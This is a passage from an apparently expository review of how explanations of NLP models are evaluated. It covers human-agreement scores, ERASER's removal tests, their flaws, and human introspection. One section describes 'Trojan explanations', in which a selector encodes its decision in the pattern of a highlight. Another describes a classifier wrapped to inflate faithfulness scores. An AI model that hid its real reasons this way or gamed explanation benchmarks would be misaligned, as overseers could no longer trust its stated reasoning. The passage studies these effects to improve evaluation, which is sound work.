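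*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) reports a very low BLEU score between the original CoS-E explanations and new ones that another group wrote for the same questions. This is probably both because the originals are bad and because BLEU gives low scores when two people explain the same thing in their own words.

The explanations in e-SNLI are better, but many follow a template. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021) reports that Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment. They counted uninformative templates as errors, searched the whole dataset for 56 such templates, and had workers rewrite the 11% of explanations that matched.

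Plenty of formulaic wording remained, and a classifier that sees only the explanation can pick the correct label 97% of the time. A model can easily score well by reusing this wording, without having a reason. For example, "Swing does not imply garden and laughing does not imply summer" shares seven of eleven words with the explanation quoted earlier, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." It gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.64, although the sentence it is supposed to explain mentions neither a garden nor summer.

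ECQA (2021) is a rewritten set of explanations for the questions in CoS-E. Its writers explained why the correct option is right and why the other four are wrong. Sun and colleagues showed raters both versions for 120 questions, and the raters found background knowledge in 86% of the ECQA explanations and 30% of those from CoS-E. Raters also compared 100 explanations from each dataset with ones that only turned the question and answer into a statement. They preferred the ECQA explanation 73% of the time and the CoS-E explanation 3% of the time, and in the CoS-E comparisons they usually preferred neither.

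Even ECQA's explanations vary in quality. Kunz and colleagues judged that only 49% of them gave a valid line of reasoning for the label. They had split the explanations by answer option into pieces of about eleven words, so some pieces may have looked worse alone than in the full text. It is also easier for an explanation to add knowledge than to give valid reasoning based on it.

### When the reference is the weaker text

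By 2021, readers often preferred a model's explanations to the human-written references. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 the correct answers to 250 questions per dataset and asked it to explain them. Three crowdworkers then compared each explanation with the human one. The results below are for prompts containing examples that the researchers had written carefully.

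| Dataset | Preferred the human explanation | Tie | Preferred GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-3 did worse on all three datasets when the prompt included examples from them. On CoS-E, it reproduced a misspelled phrase about rivers that recurs in the human explanations. GPT-3 is now very old, and a current model would presumably win more of these comparisons, which would make the human explanations even less suitable as a target.

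One question asks what results from applying for a job. The CoS-E reference is "being employed applying for job". GPT-3 wrote "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome", and all three raters preferred it. Its ROUGE-1 score against the reference is 0.53. ECQA's explanation adds the missing step, that applicants first attend an interview, and the sentence containing that step also scores 0.53. A text scores 1 only if it consists of the same five words as the reference.

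When the reference explanation is weak, a similarity score measures how closely the machine's explanation matches what the crowdworkers wrote, including their mistakes. A low score shows that the two texts differ but not which is better, and improving the machine's explanation can lower the score further. A language-model judge has the same problem if the researcher tells it to treat the reference as correct and complete.

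Kayser and colleagues avoided this by having people rate the human and machine explanations for each picture without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the human explanations averaged 79.3 and the best model's explanations averaged 68.5. The human average shows how good the reference explanations were, which a similarity score can't show.

### What raters reward besides content

Wiegreffe and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation was acceptable overall and compared their responses with ratings of its specific qualities. Acceptability correlated most with grammar (0.31), less with support for the label (0.22) and factual accuracy (0.17), and hardly at all with new information (0.05). In pilot studies, the researchers also found it hard not to mark down an explanation when they disagreed with the label, so they gave GPT-3 the correct labels.

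Longer explanations also tend to get higher ratings. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote explanations of film recommendations from prompts with different amounts of information. Fourteen language models rated the explanations on six qualities, including transparency and satisfaction, and 216 people rated a sample of 100. Word count correlated with people's ratings at 0.458 and with the models' ratings at 0.506. Both groups also gave higher ratings to texts that were harder to read, and this effect was stronger for the models.

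A program that only counted words would therefore have predicted people's ratings in this study better than any similarity score in the earlier table did in its own study. The comparison is loose, because the materials differ and about 17 people rated each explanation here, which makes the average rating more stable. But it suggests that a judge's correlation with people's ratings means little unless it is clearly higher than the correlation between length and those ratings. If people and models both favour long texts, they will agree to some extent even when neither has checked the content.

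Longer explanations might have been rated higher because they seemed more informative, so the study does not prove that length itself raised the ratings. The shortest explanations, about one sentence long, came from a prompt containing only the path the recommendation system had followed from the user to the film, while longer ones often said more about the user's tastes.

Explanations that people rated higher were not necessarily more truthful. People gave the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, to explanations whose writer knew neither the user's viewing history nor the system's path, and so invented the user's preferences. They gave the lowest, 3.12, to the short explanations based on the real path. The language models also ranked these short explanations last, and ranked the invented ones second.

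People object to length when asked about it directly, as the ratings of software explanations show. They may want a short explanation and still find a long one more convincing. To separate length from content, researchers could have people rate short and padded versions of the same reasons, and check whether a judge gives the padded version extra credit.

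## Why a match with people does not show what the model relied on

An agreement score, for highlights or free text, takes no account of the model whose answer needs explaining. This omission matters unless convincing explanations are reliably faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we cannot assume they are, and that asking people for their judgement does not help.

### Two classifiers with the same explanation

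Suppose two classifiers both label the Corwin review negative, the first because of the complaints and the second because of the director's name. Each classifier's explanation highlights the two complaints, exactly as the human reader did, so both explanations have a token F1 of 1.

The explanation is false for the second classifier. Replacing "Corwin" with another name would switch the second classifier's answer to "positive", while the first would still answer "negative". Finding this difference requires running the classifiers on another input.

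Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, as opposed to convincing, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. For the same reason, annotators writing a reference explanation can record only what the model should have relied on, not what it did rely on.

When the model is wrong, a faithful explanation can score badly. Suppose the second classifier reads a glowing review of Corwin's next film and labels it negative because of the name. The annotators marked the praise. A faithful explanation highlights "Corwin" and scores zero, while one that highlights the praise scores well, even though praise is no reason for a negative label. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human references at all, since a method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

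They also reject the idea that an explanation must be faithful if it helps people make better decisions. Their counterexample is a deliberately absurd system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users accept the answers with highlighted words, so their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. The improvement shows only that the explanations look better when the model is right, which is useful to know but different from faithfulness.

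The danger is greatest when someone acts on the reasons an explanation gives. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation gives the model's reasons. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. An implausible one would at least have given the judge a reason to ask questions.

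*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that agreement with a human explanation is not even evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. It claims that faithfulness depends on the explanation and the model, while plausibility depends on the explanation and the human reference, so the two are statistically independent for any given explanation. The paper therefore rejects the argument that an explanation highlighting the words readers respond to has a fair chance of being right because a classifier trained on labelled reviews has had every opportunity to learn those words.

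That argument works only if the model and the human reference have no other connection, but both usually depend on what the review says. If readers find "miserable" decisive, a competent classifier probably gives it some weight too. So agreement is weak evidence about a model that performs well. It is least useful for finding something unexpected that a model has learned, which is a common reason for wanting an explanation.

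### Two causes of one score

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* makes a second, independent argument. A model learns to use certain features of the input, and an explanation method reports what those features are. The paper compares the method to a telescope, which does not produce the objects it reveals. Because an explanation depends on both the model and the method, an agreement score measures the two together.

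A low score may mean that the classifier relied on the name "Corwin" and the method correctly highlighted it, or that the classifier relied on the complaints and the method missed them. A high score is just as ambiguous, because a faulty method can highlight the complaints when the classifier relied on the name, which hides the classifier's flaw.

What a rise in the score means depends on what the researchers changed:

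- If they retrain the classifier and keep the same explanation method, a higher score suggests that the classifier now relies more on the words people use. This may be a real improvement in the classifier, but the method is the same as before.
- If they keep the classifier and switch to another method, the classifier's reasons cannot have improved. The new method just reports words that people find more convincing, and it does so for wrong answers as well as right ones.
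- If they train both at once, the score can't separate the two effects.

The paper assumes throughout that the methods are already reasonably faithful. Without that assumption, the second case is worse, because the new method may have scored higher by being less accurate about the classifier. Yet comparisons of attribution methods usually test several methods on one model, as in the second case. The paper adds that a method chosen for its plausibility on one model may lose that advantage on another.

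### Removing words to see what happens

Testing faithfulness requires running the model again. DeYoung and colleagues included two such tests in ERASER. Let $m(x)_j$ be the model's confidence in its original answer $j$ when it reads the whole text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. The scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

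where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. The comprehensiveness score is the fall in confidence when the highlighted words are gone, so a higher value is better. The sufficiency score is the fall in confidence when only the highlighted words remain, so a lower value is better. Either can be negative, which means that the model became more confident.

Suppose the classifier that relies on the director's name is 90% confident that the Corwin review is negative. The table gives invented but typical results for two explanations of that answer.

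| Highlighted words | Token F1 with the human reader | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "badly put together", "pacing is miserable" | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "Corwin" | 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Both tests favour the explanation with no human agreement at all.

For methods that score every word, the result also depends on how many words the researcher removes. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeated each test with the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. They did the same with random word scores, because deleting enough words will affect a model's output regardless of which words are deleted.

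### Attention against LIME

DeYoung and colleagues ran these tests on the same methods they had scored against human highlights using AUPRC. For each dataset, attention and LIME explained the same model, so any difference between their scores comes from the methods.

| Dataset | AUPRC, attention | AUPRC, LIME | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, attention | Sufficiency, LIME |
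|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.023 | −0.128 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.154 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.093 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.014 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.052 | −0.079 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.143 |
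| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.389 |

Attention agrees better with people on five of the seven datasets, but LIME has better faithfulness scores (comprehensiveness and sufficiency) on all seven. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME leads on every measure. Someone who chose a method by its agreement with people would therefore have picked the one with worse faithfulness scores on the other five datasets.

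Of the five reversals, those on Movie Reviews and MultiRC are the clearest. On MultiRC, the words that attention ranked highest matched the human highlights better than LIME's did, but removing them lowered the model's confidence hardly more than removing random words. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, the gaps in comprehensiveness are only 0.008 and 0.018, and attention's high AUPRC may be an artifact of tied scores. The models for these two datasets were also poor, with F1 scores of 0.429 and 0.471, so they may have relied little on particular words, leaving little for any method to find. On CoS-E, attention agreed with the human highlights barely better than random word scores did.

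The comparison also favours LIME. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, note that many explanation methods choose words by observing how the model's output changes on parts of the input. LIME, one of these methods, looks for words whose absence changes the prediction, and the comprehensiveness score rewards finding such words. LIME's lead is therefore partly a result of how the test works, though this does not defend attention if removal is the right test.

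### Training a model to agree

Researchers can also raise agreement directly by training a model on human highlights. DeYoung and colleagues trained two versions of Lei and colleagues' word-selecting model, one with human highlights and one without. In the table, the prediction score is accuracy for CoS-E and an F1 score averaged over the labels for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Prediction score, with highlights | Prediction score, without | IoU F1, with highlights | IoU F1, without |
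|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.218 | 0.000 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.271 | 0.000 |
| CoS-E | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.255 | 0.000 |
| e-SNLI | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.693 | 0.261 |

On FEVER, the two versions predict equally well, but only the one with human highlights agrees with people at all. The other has a token F1 of 0.000, so it selected essentially none of the words in the reference. It was not just guessing, because its predictions scored above 0.5, the limit for a model that gives every claim the same verdict. It must have found usable information outside the marked sentences, perhaps in the wording of the claims.

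The zeros on MultiRC and CoS-E are less informative because DeYoung and colleagues report that word selection broke down during training on those datasets. The e-SNLI result is probably the fairest comparison, since both versions worked. The difference in prediction there is small, but agreement is more than twice as high with human highlights.

A model can therefore do a task well without using the evidence people would choose, and training can make its highlights more like theirs with little effect on its answers. In this design, though, the network that predicts the answer receives only the highlighted words, so changing the highlights also changes its input. DeYoung and colleagues regard these highlights as faithful by construction and report only agreement scores for them.

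### Why selecting the input does not settle the matter

Models of this kind consist of a selector $m_s$, which reads the whole text $x$ and produces a highlight $h$, and a predictor $m_p$, which sees only the highlighted words:

$$h = m_s(x), \qquad m(x) = m_p(h \odot x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that words outside the highlight are removed, so the predictor cannot use them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows why the highlight may still be an incomplete account of the evidence: the selector receives the full text and could make the decision itself.

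In the simplest case, the selector encodes its decision in the pattern of the highlight. For example, it could highlight words near the beginning of a positive review and words near the end of a negative one. The predictor could then recover the label from the position of the words without using their meaning. The selector could also highlight commas for one label and full stops for the other, or more words for one label than for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg call these "Trojan explanations". The highlight determines the prediction, but not in the way a reader would assume.

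To test whether this could happen in practice, they trained a separate classifier to predict the decisions of three such models from the pattern of highlighting, without any of the words. For Lei and colleagues' model, the classifier scored 69.1 on the IMDB film reviews, where guessing would score 50, and 41.4 on AG News, where guessing would score 25. It scored lower for FRESH, a system that trains its selector and predictor separately, at 54.2 and 35.4.

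In a second experiment, the classifier received only the length of the highlighted text and counts of its capital letters and characters such as commas, dashes and brackets. In every reported combination of model and dataset, it predicted the model's decisions better from these counts than from the same counts for the full text. On IMDB, for example, the score rose from 51.2 with the full text to 57.8 with the highlights from Lei and colleagues' model.

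Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used such signals. Some of the patterns may simply reflect how reviews are written. If reviewers tend to praise a film first and complain later, highlights chosen only for their content will fall in different places in positive and negative reviews. But the predictor had access to this information, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent its use.

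In their other example, the highlights look entirely reasonable. A film review reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews more strongly than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". It has also learned to imitate human highlights, and people would not give the name of a country as a reason. So the selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

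The predictor receives the word "disappointed" only when the selector has already decided that the review is negative, so it learns to treat the word as a reliable sign of a negative review. The highlight contains everything the predictor received, and it matches what a person would choose. Yet replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the answer. In this case, training the model to agree with people hides the real reason for its answer.

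Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a fix, even though strange highlights are often the first sign of a hidden code. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, and can judge whether the reasons are good once they are visible. Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor first decides from the full text and the selector then looks for a highlight. A final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from the highlight alone. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the decision, but not that they include everything that influenced it.

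### Disputes over the removal tests

Human highlights can also score well or badly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but these scores have serious problems of their own, and DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. Without its two complaints, the Corwin review reads "The new Corwin film has a fine cast, but it is and the." A classifier trained on ordinary reviews was not trained on text like that, so its confidence may fall because evidence is missing or because the input is gibberish.

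Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this common form of the objection is too weak. They argue that for a particular trained model, the cause of the fall is clear, because removing the words changed the output. The real problem, in their view, is that training never taught the model how to treat such inputs. Its response therefore depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers it started from, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

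They illustrate this with a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder and compares the model's outputs. The importance of every word therefore depends on the output for the placeholder, which the model had no opportunity to learn because the placeholder never occurred in the training data for the task.

Their remedy is to add to the training data a copy of each text that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and the models performed much better on incomplete inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model's training covered changes of that kind.

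This works for researchers who can train the model themselves. For a model already in use, it means testing a different model from the one that made the decision. The same difficulty affects an older approach, in which researchers remove the supposedly important words from the whole dataset, train a new model and measure how much worse it performs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that a small drop in performance could mean either that the explanation was unfaithful or that the remaining words contained the same information. If every bad review contains two complaints, a new model can learn from the second after researchers delete the first, even if the original model relied on the first.

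### Inflating the scores

Hsia and colleagues showed that the scores need not depend much on the explanations. They wrapped an existing classifier in a program that detected whether the input was a normal text, only the highlighted words, or a text with those words removed. For normal texts, the program returned the classifier's usual answer. For the highlighted words alone, it reported 100% confidence in the original label, and for texts without them, it reported 0% confidence in it.

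On ERASER's film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score for attention from 0.18 to 0.89. The classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4, and its answers and highlights for normal reviews did not change. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 with the unmodified classifier. Sufficiency improved much less, because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the highlighted words.

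The result shows that two systems with identical answers and highlights on every real review can get scores of 0.18 and 0.89. A leaderboard based on these scores would reward developers for changing how a model responds to mutilated texts, which real users never submit. The result does not mean that published scores are fraudulent, since few developers would build a program like this one by accident.

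Some later tests are meant to disrupt the text less. They keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score, rather than deleting a fixed set of words, so the scores determine how much of the text remains. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies this as a flaw. If one method's scores average 0.7 and another's average 0.3, the first keeps about seven words in ten and the second about three. The first may then do better on sufficiency only because the model receives more of the text.

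Their correction raises all of a method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With this correction, their own attribution method did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. The experiments used Llama and Mistral language models.

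### Models that answer without the evidence

Large language models may have already learned the answer in training, a difficulty that rarely arose with the small classifiers of 2020. If a passage states that Paris is the capital of France, deleting that sentence won't stop a language model from answering a question about it. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models may still predict a text's sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment has been removed. Models also answer questions when the input lacks the information needed.

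If a model gives the same answer after the highlighted words are removed, the removal test can't show whether it relied on them when they were present. The model may never have relied on them, and Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be read as evidence against the explanation. But the model may also have used the words when they were there and used stored knowledge when they were not.

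A language model can refuse to answer when words are deleted from its prompt, and a careless evaluation might count the refusal as a large effect of the missing words. Answers can also vary between runs of the same prompt or change because of a missing comma. A researcher who deletes a word therefore has to check whether the output changes more than it would by chance or after a trivial edit.

The tests also assume that each word contributes separately. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption in their first paper, without endorsing it, and it often fails. If "badly" and "miserable" are each enough for a negative label, removing either one changes little, even though the classifier may use both. Words can also matter in combination. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" matters because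 it occurs in both the claim and the evidence. A separate score for each word can't represent that match.

### When faithfulness tests disagree

Even if a model handled incomplete texts perfectly, it would still be unclear which test to use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight criteria, including ERASER's two, and proves that some of them can rank the same explanations of the same answer in opposite orders.

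Their proof uses an invented model with four input features, which one can think of as four words. With all four present, the model's confidence is 1.00 after rescaling. Three explanations each highlight two words:

| Highlighted words | Confidence with only them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
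| Second and third | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Third and fourth | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Of these explanations, the second scores best on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. Neither includes the first word, although removing that word alone lowers the model's confidence by 0.60, at least four times as much as removing any other single word. The first explanation scores best on another criterion, which checks whether an explanation's importance scores predict the effect of each removal.

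None of these results is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a highlight has no definite meaning until somebody assigns one. It may mean that the answer depends on the highlighted words, or that those words are enough to produce the answer, and one can be true while the other is false. Researchers should choose the test that matches the intended meaning and justify that choice by what people will use the explanation for. But the disagreement does not support agreement scores, because all eight criteria judge an explanation by the model's own outputs, not by a human reference.

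Jacovi and Goldberg expected strict faithfulness to be impossible to achieve, because any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about some inputs. They called for measures of how faithful an explanation is, so that researchers could say when a method is faithful enough for a particular task. Shanklin and colleagues use loan refusals to show how much the task matters. A US lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it scored.

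Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

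Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would fix this notice but fail in other cases. If two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so the method would rank both as having no effect.

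## How human rationales fare on tests made for machines

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are tests designed for machine highlights, but researchers can also run them on human highlights. Carton and colleagues did this in 2020 with highlights from six datasets. The results matter for agreement scores because a machine that copied the human highlights exactly would get the same results.

Four of the six datasets (Movie Reviews, FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI) belong to ERASER, and the other two are WikiAttack and SST. Nobody had highlighted reasons in SST, but people had rated the sentiment of every phrase in each extract. As rationales, Carton and colleagues used the phrases with stronger sentiment than any smaller phrase inside them.

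The researchers trained four kinds of model. Logistic regression adds up word weights, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The other two, an LSTM and RoBERTa, are neural networks. The LSTM reads a text word by word. RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT and was the most accurate of the four.

Carton and colleagues reversed the sufficiency score so that higher is better, and they counted a rise in confidence as no change:

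$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max(0,\; m(x)_j - m(r)_j)$$

On five of the six datasets, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was about 0.3 to 0.5, meaning that deleting all the highlighted text lowered RoBERTa's confidence by about 30 to 50 percentage points on average. Comprehensiveness was far lower for the two simpler models.

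### Bad highlights and bad tests

A low score can be the annotator's fault or the test's. Carton and colleagues give two examples of each.

| Dataset | What the annotator did | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Left out the album's title when marking evidence that *No Way Out* appeared in 1997 | 0.005 | 0.224 | Annotator |
| WikiAttack | Marked one insult and missed a second | 1.0 | 0.001 | Annotator |
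| e-SNLI | Marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction between two sentences about a man on a couch | 0.002 | 0.999 | Test |
| WikiAttack | Marked nothing, because the comment is harmless | 0.971 | 0.0 | Test |

In the FEVER example, the evidence is "It was released on July 1, 1997", and without the title nobody can tell what "it" is. In the first WikiAttack example, the model can detect an attack from either the insult the annotator marked or the one the annotator missed, so deleting the marked one barely changes the model's prediction.

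An empty highlight for the harmless comment gets a sufficiency of 0.971. The model has learned to predict "no attack" unless it detects evidence of one, so it makes that prediction even when it receives no text. The score reflects this default and would be the same for any harmless comment that the model classified with equal confidence.

The e-SNLI example is more debatable. Carton and colleagues consider the two words sufficient and blame the model for not learning that sitting and lying exclude each other. But "sits" and "laying" alone don't show that both sentences are about the same man. The comprehensiveness of 0.999 means that the model no longer gave its answer when the two words were removed, so it did depend on them, but it may also have needed the rest of the sentences.

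### Correcting for the model's default

To correct for defaults, Carton and colleagues also measure the model's confidence in the same answer when the input is empty. Call its confidence $f$ on the full text, $r$ on the highlight alone, $w$ on the text without the highlight, and $e$ on empty input. When $f$ is the highest of these, their corrected scores simplify to

$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = \frac{r - e}{f - e}, \qquad \text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{f - w}{f - e}$$

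with results below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. The first is the share of the confidence gained from the text that the highlight alone can supply. The second is the share that disappears when the highlight does.

Suppose the model is 95% confident on the full text, 91% on the highlight alone and 90% on empty input. The uncorrected sufficiency is high, at 1 − (0.95 − 0.91) = 0.96. But the full text raises confidence by only five points over empty input, and the highlight raises it by one, so the normalised sufficiency is 0.20. If confidence without the highlight is 92%, normalisation raises comprehensiveness from 0.03 to 0.60.

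The correction also explains much of the surprising result for RoBERTa. A weak model is often unsure even when it has the whole text, so its confidence can't fall far. In this invented example, the weak model gets the better sufficiency score, although the highlight gives it much less of what it gained from the text:

| Model | Full text | Highlight alone | Empty input | Sufficiency | Normalised sufficiency |
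|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Strong | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

In Carton and colleagues' results, normalisation generally removed the simpler models' advantage, but logistic regression on SST still scored very high on both measures. Its confidence was often only 0.5 to 0.7, so normalising its scores meant dividing by a very small gap. In the invented example, raising the weak model's confidence on the highlight from 0.53 to 0.58 would raise its normalised sufficiency from 0.30 to 0.80. The correction is therefore least reliable for models that learn little from the text.

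Before normalisation, deleting the evidence in FEVER affected "refutes" answers more than "supports" answers. Normalisation mostly closed this gap, which suggests that it came from the model's default answer. In Movie Reviews and MultiRC, highlights for the negative label were still more comprehensive than those for the positive label after normalisation.

Even the corrected scores depend on when training stops. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but the scores for the same human highlights kept changing. Small differences in score between two sets of highlights may therefore reflect the training run more than the highlights.

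### Training a model on the highlights alone

A model's confidence can also fall without a loss of accuracy. Carton and colleagues compared RoBERTa's accuracy when it was trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts but tested on highlights, and trained and tested on highlights. Training on highlights lets the model adapt to fragments before it is tested on them.

In four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate in at least one of the conditions where it saw only human highlights at test time than it was with full texts, even though the full texts include the highlights. On MultiRC, human highlights had a sufficiency of 0.85, and accuracy rose when a model trained on full texts received only the highlights. On SST, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell.

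This can happen because sufficiency measures how closely the model's answer from the highlight alone matches its answer from the full text, whether or not the full-text answer was right. If the full text misleads the model and the highlight leads it to the correct answer, the highlight scores lower. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) similarly finds that sufficiency reflects interference from the text around a human highlight, and that highly informative highlights are not likely to help a model classify the text correctly.

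Training on highlights improved accuracy on highlights in four datasets, and the gain was significant for e-SNLI. In three of the four, the retrained model also beat the one that used full texts. Carton and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign for using human rationales in training, because a model that learned to select the same words as people might make better predictions.

The e-SNLI result calls for caution, though, because annotators were not allowed to highlight anything in the first sentence of a neutral pair. A model trained on highlights could learn that a first sentence with no highlights means "neutral" without understanding the second sentence. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that differences in highlighting between labels probably contributed to the unusual result. A system that has to choose its own highlights for a new text would not get this clue unless it had already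 worked out the label.

### Removing a highlight bit by bit

A highlight that covers the whole text gets the best possible scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it is useless as an explanation. To find unnecessary words in highlights, Carton and colleagues deleted a random 5% of the highlighted words, then 10%, and so on up to 100%. They repeated the deletions several times at each step and plotted the average normalised scores as "fidelity curves".

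When a word leaves the highlight, it joins the rest of the text. Sufficiency then shows whether the remaining highlight still works, and comprehensiveness shows whether the model can use the word that left. The two curves together suggest what kind of words the highlight contains:

| Highlighted words | Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls |
|---|---|---|
| Few, and each informative | Fast | Fast |
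| Redundant: several words give the same evidence | Slowly | Fast |
| Irrelevant | Slowly | Slowly |
| Dependent: the words work only together | Fast | Slowly |

In the Corwin review, "badly" and "miserable" are redundant. If "badly" is removed from the highlight, "miserable" still supports the negative label, so sufficiency stays high. But the rest of the text now contains "badly", so the model can reach the same answer without the highlight, and comprehensiveness falls. The album's title and release date are dependent, because neither is useful without the other.

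Highlights in Movie Reviews, WikiAttack and SST followed the redundant pattern, while those in e-SNLI and MultiRC mostly followed the dependent one. This makes sense for MultiRC, whose questions require information from several sentences. In FEVER, both curves fell fast. Carton and colleagues describe this in their text as a sign of irrelevant words, but in their table of patterns they associate it with brevity.

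This difference affects how heavily an agreement score should penalize a missing word. Half of a redundant highlight may still contain a complete reason, but half of a dependent highlight may contain none. Token F1 penalizes both omissions equally. With only six datasets, however, Carton and colleagues could not tell whether the patterns came from the tasks or from the annotation instructions.

### Do people know their own reasons?

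The annotators were not trying to explain RoBERTa, so none of these tests shows that they were wrong about the texts. Their highlights could still accurately show what they relied on. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people can report this accurately.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't accurately report what influenced their choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it hadn't.

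Another of their studies was in effect a removal test on readers. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The omissions changed the story's emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. But 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact.

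Like removal tests on machines, the study could miss the crib passage's contribution, because the rest of the extract may have been upsetting enough without it. The comparison also used group averages, so the passage could have increased the impact for some readers and reduced it for others.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people explain a judgment by asking what would plausibly cause such a judgment, rather than by consulting a memory of how they made it. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants read a job applicant's file and rated her, then reported how facts such as her grades or a spilled cup of coffee had affected each rating. The researchers had varied these facts between files, so they could calculate the actual effects.

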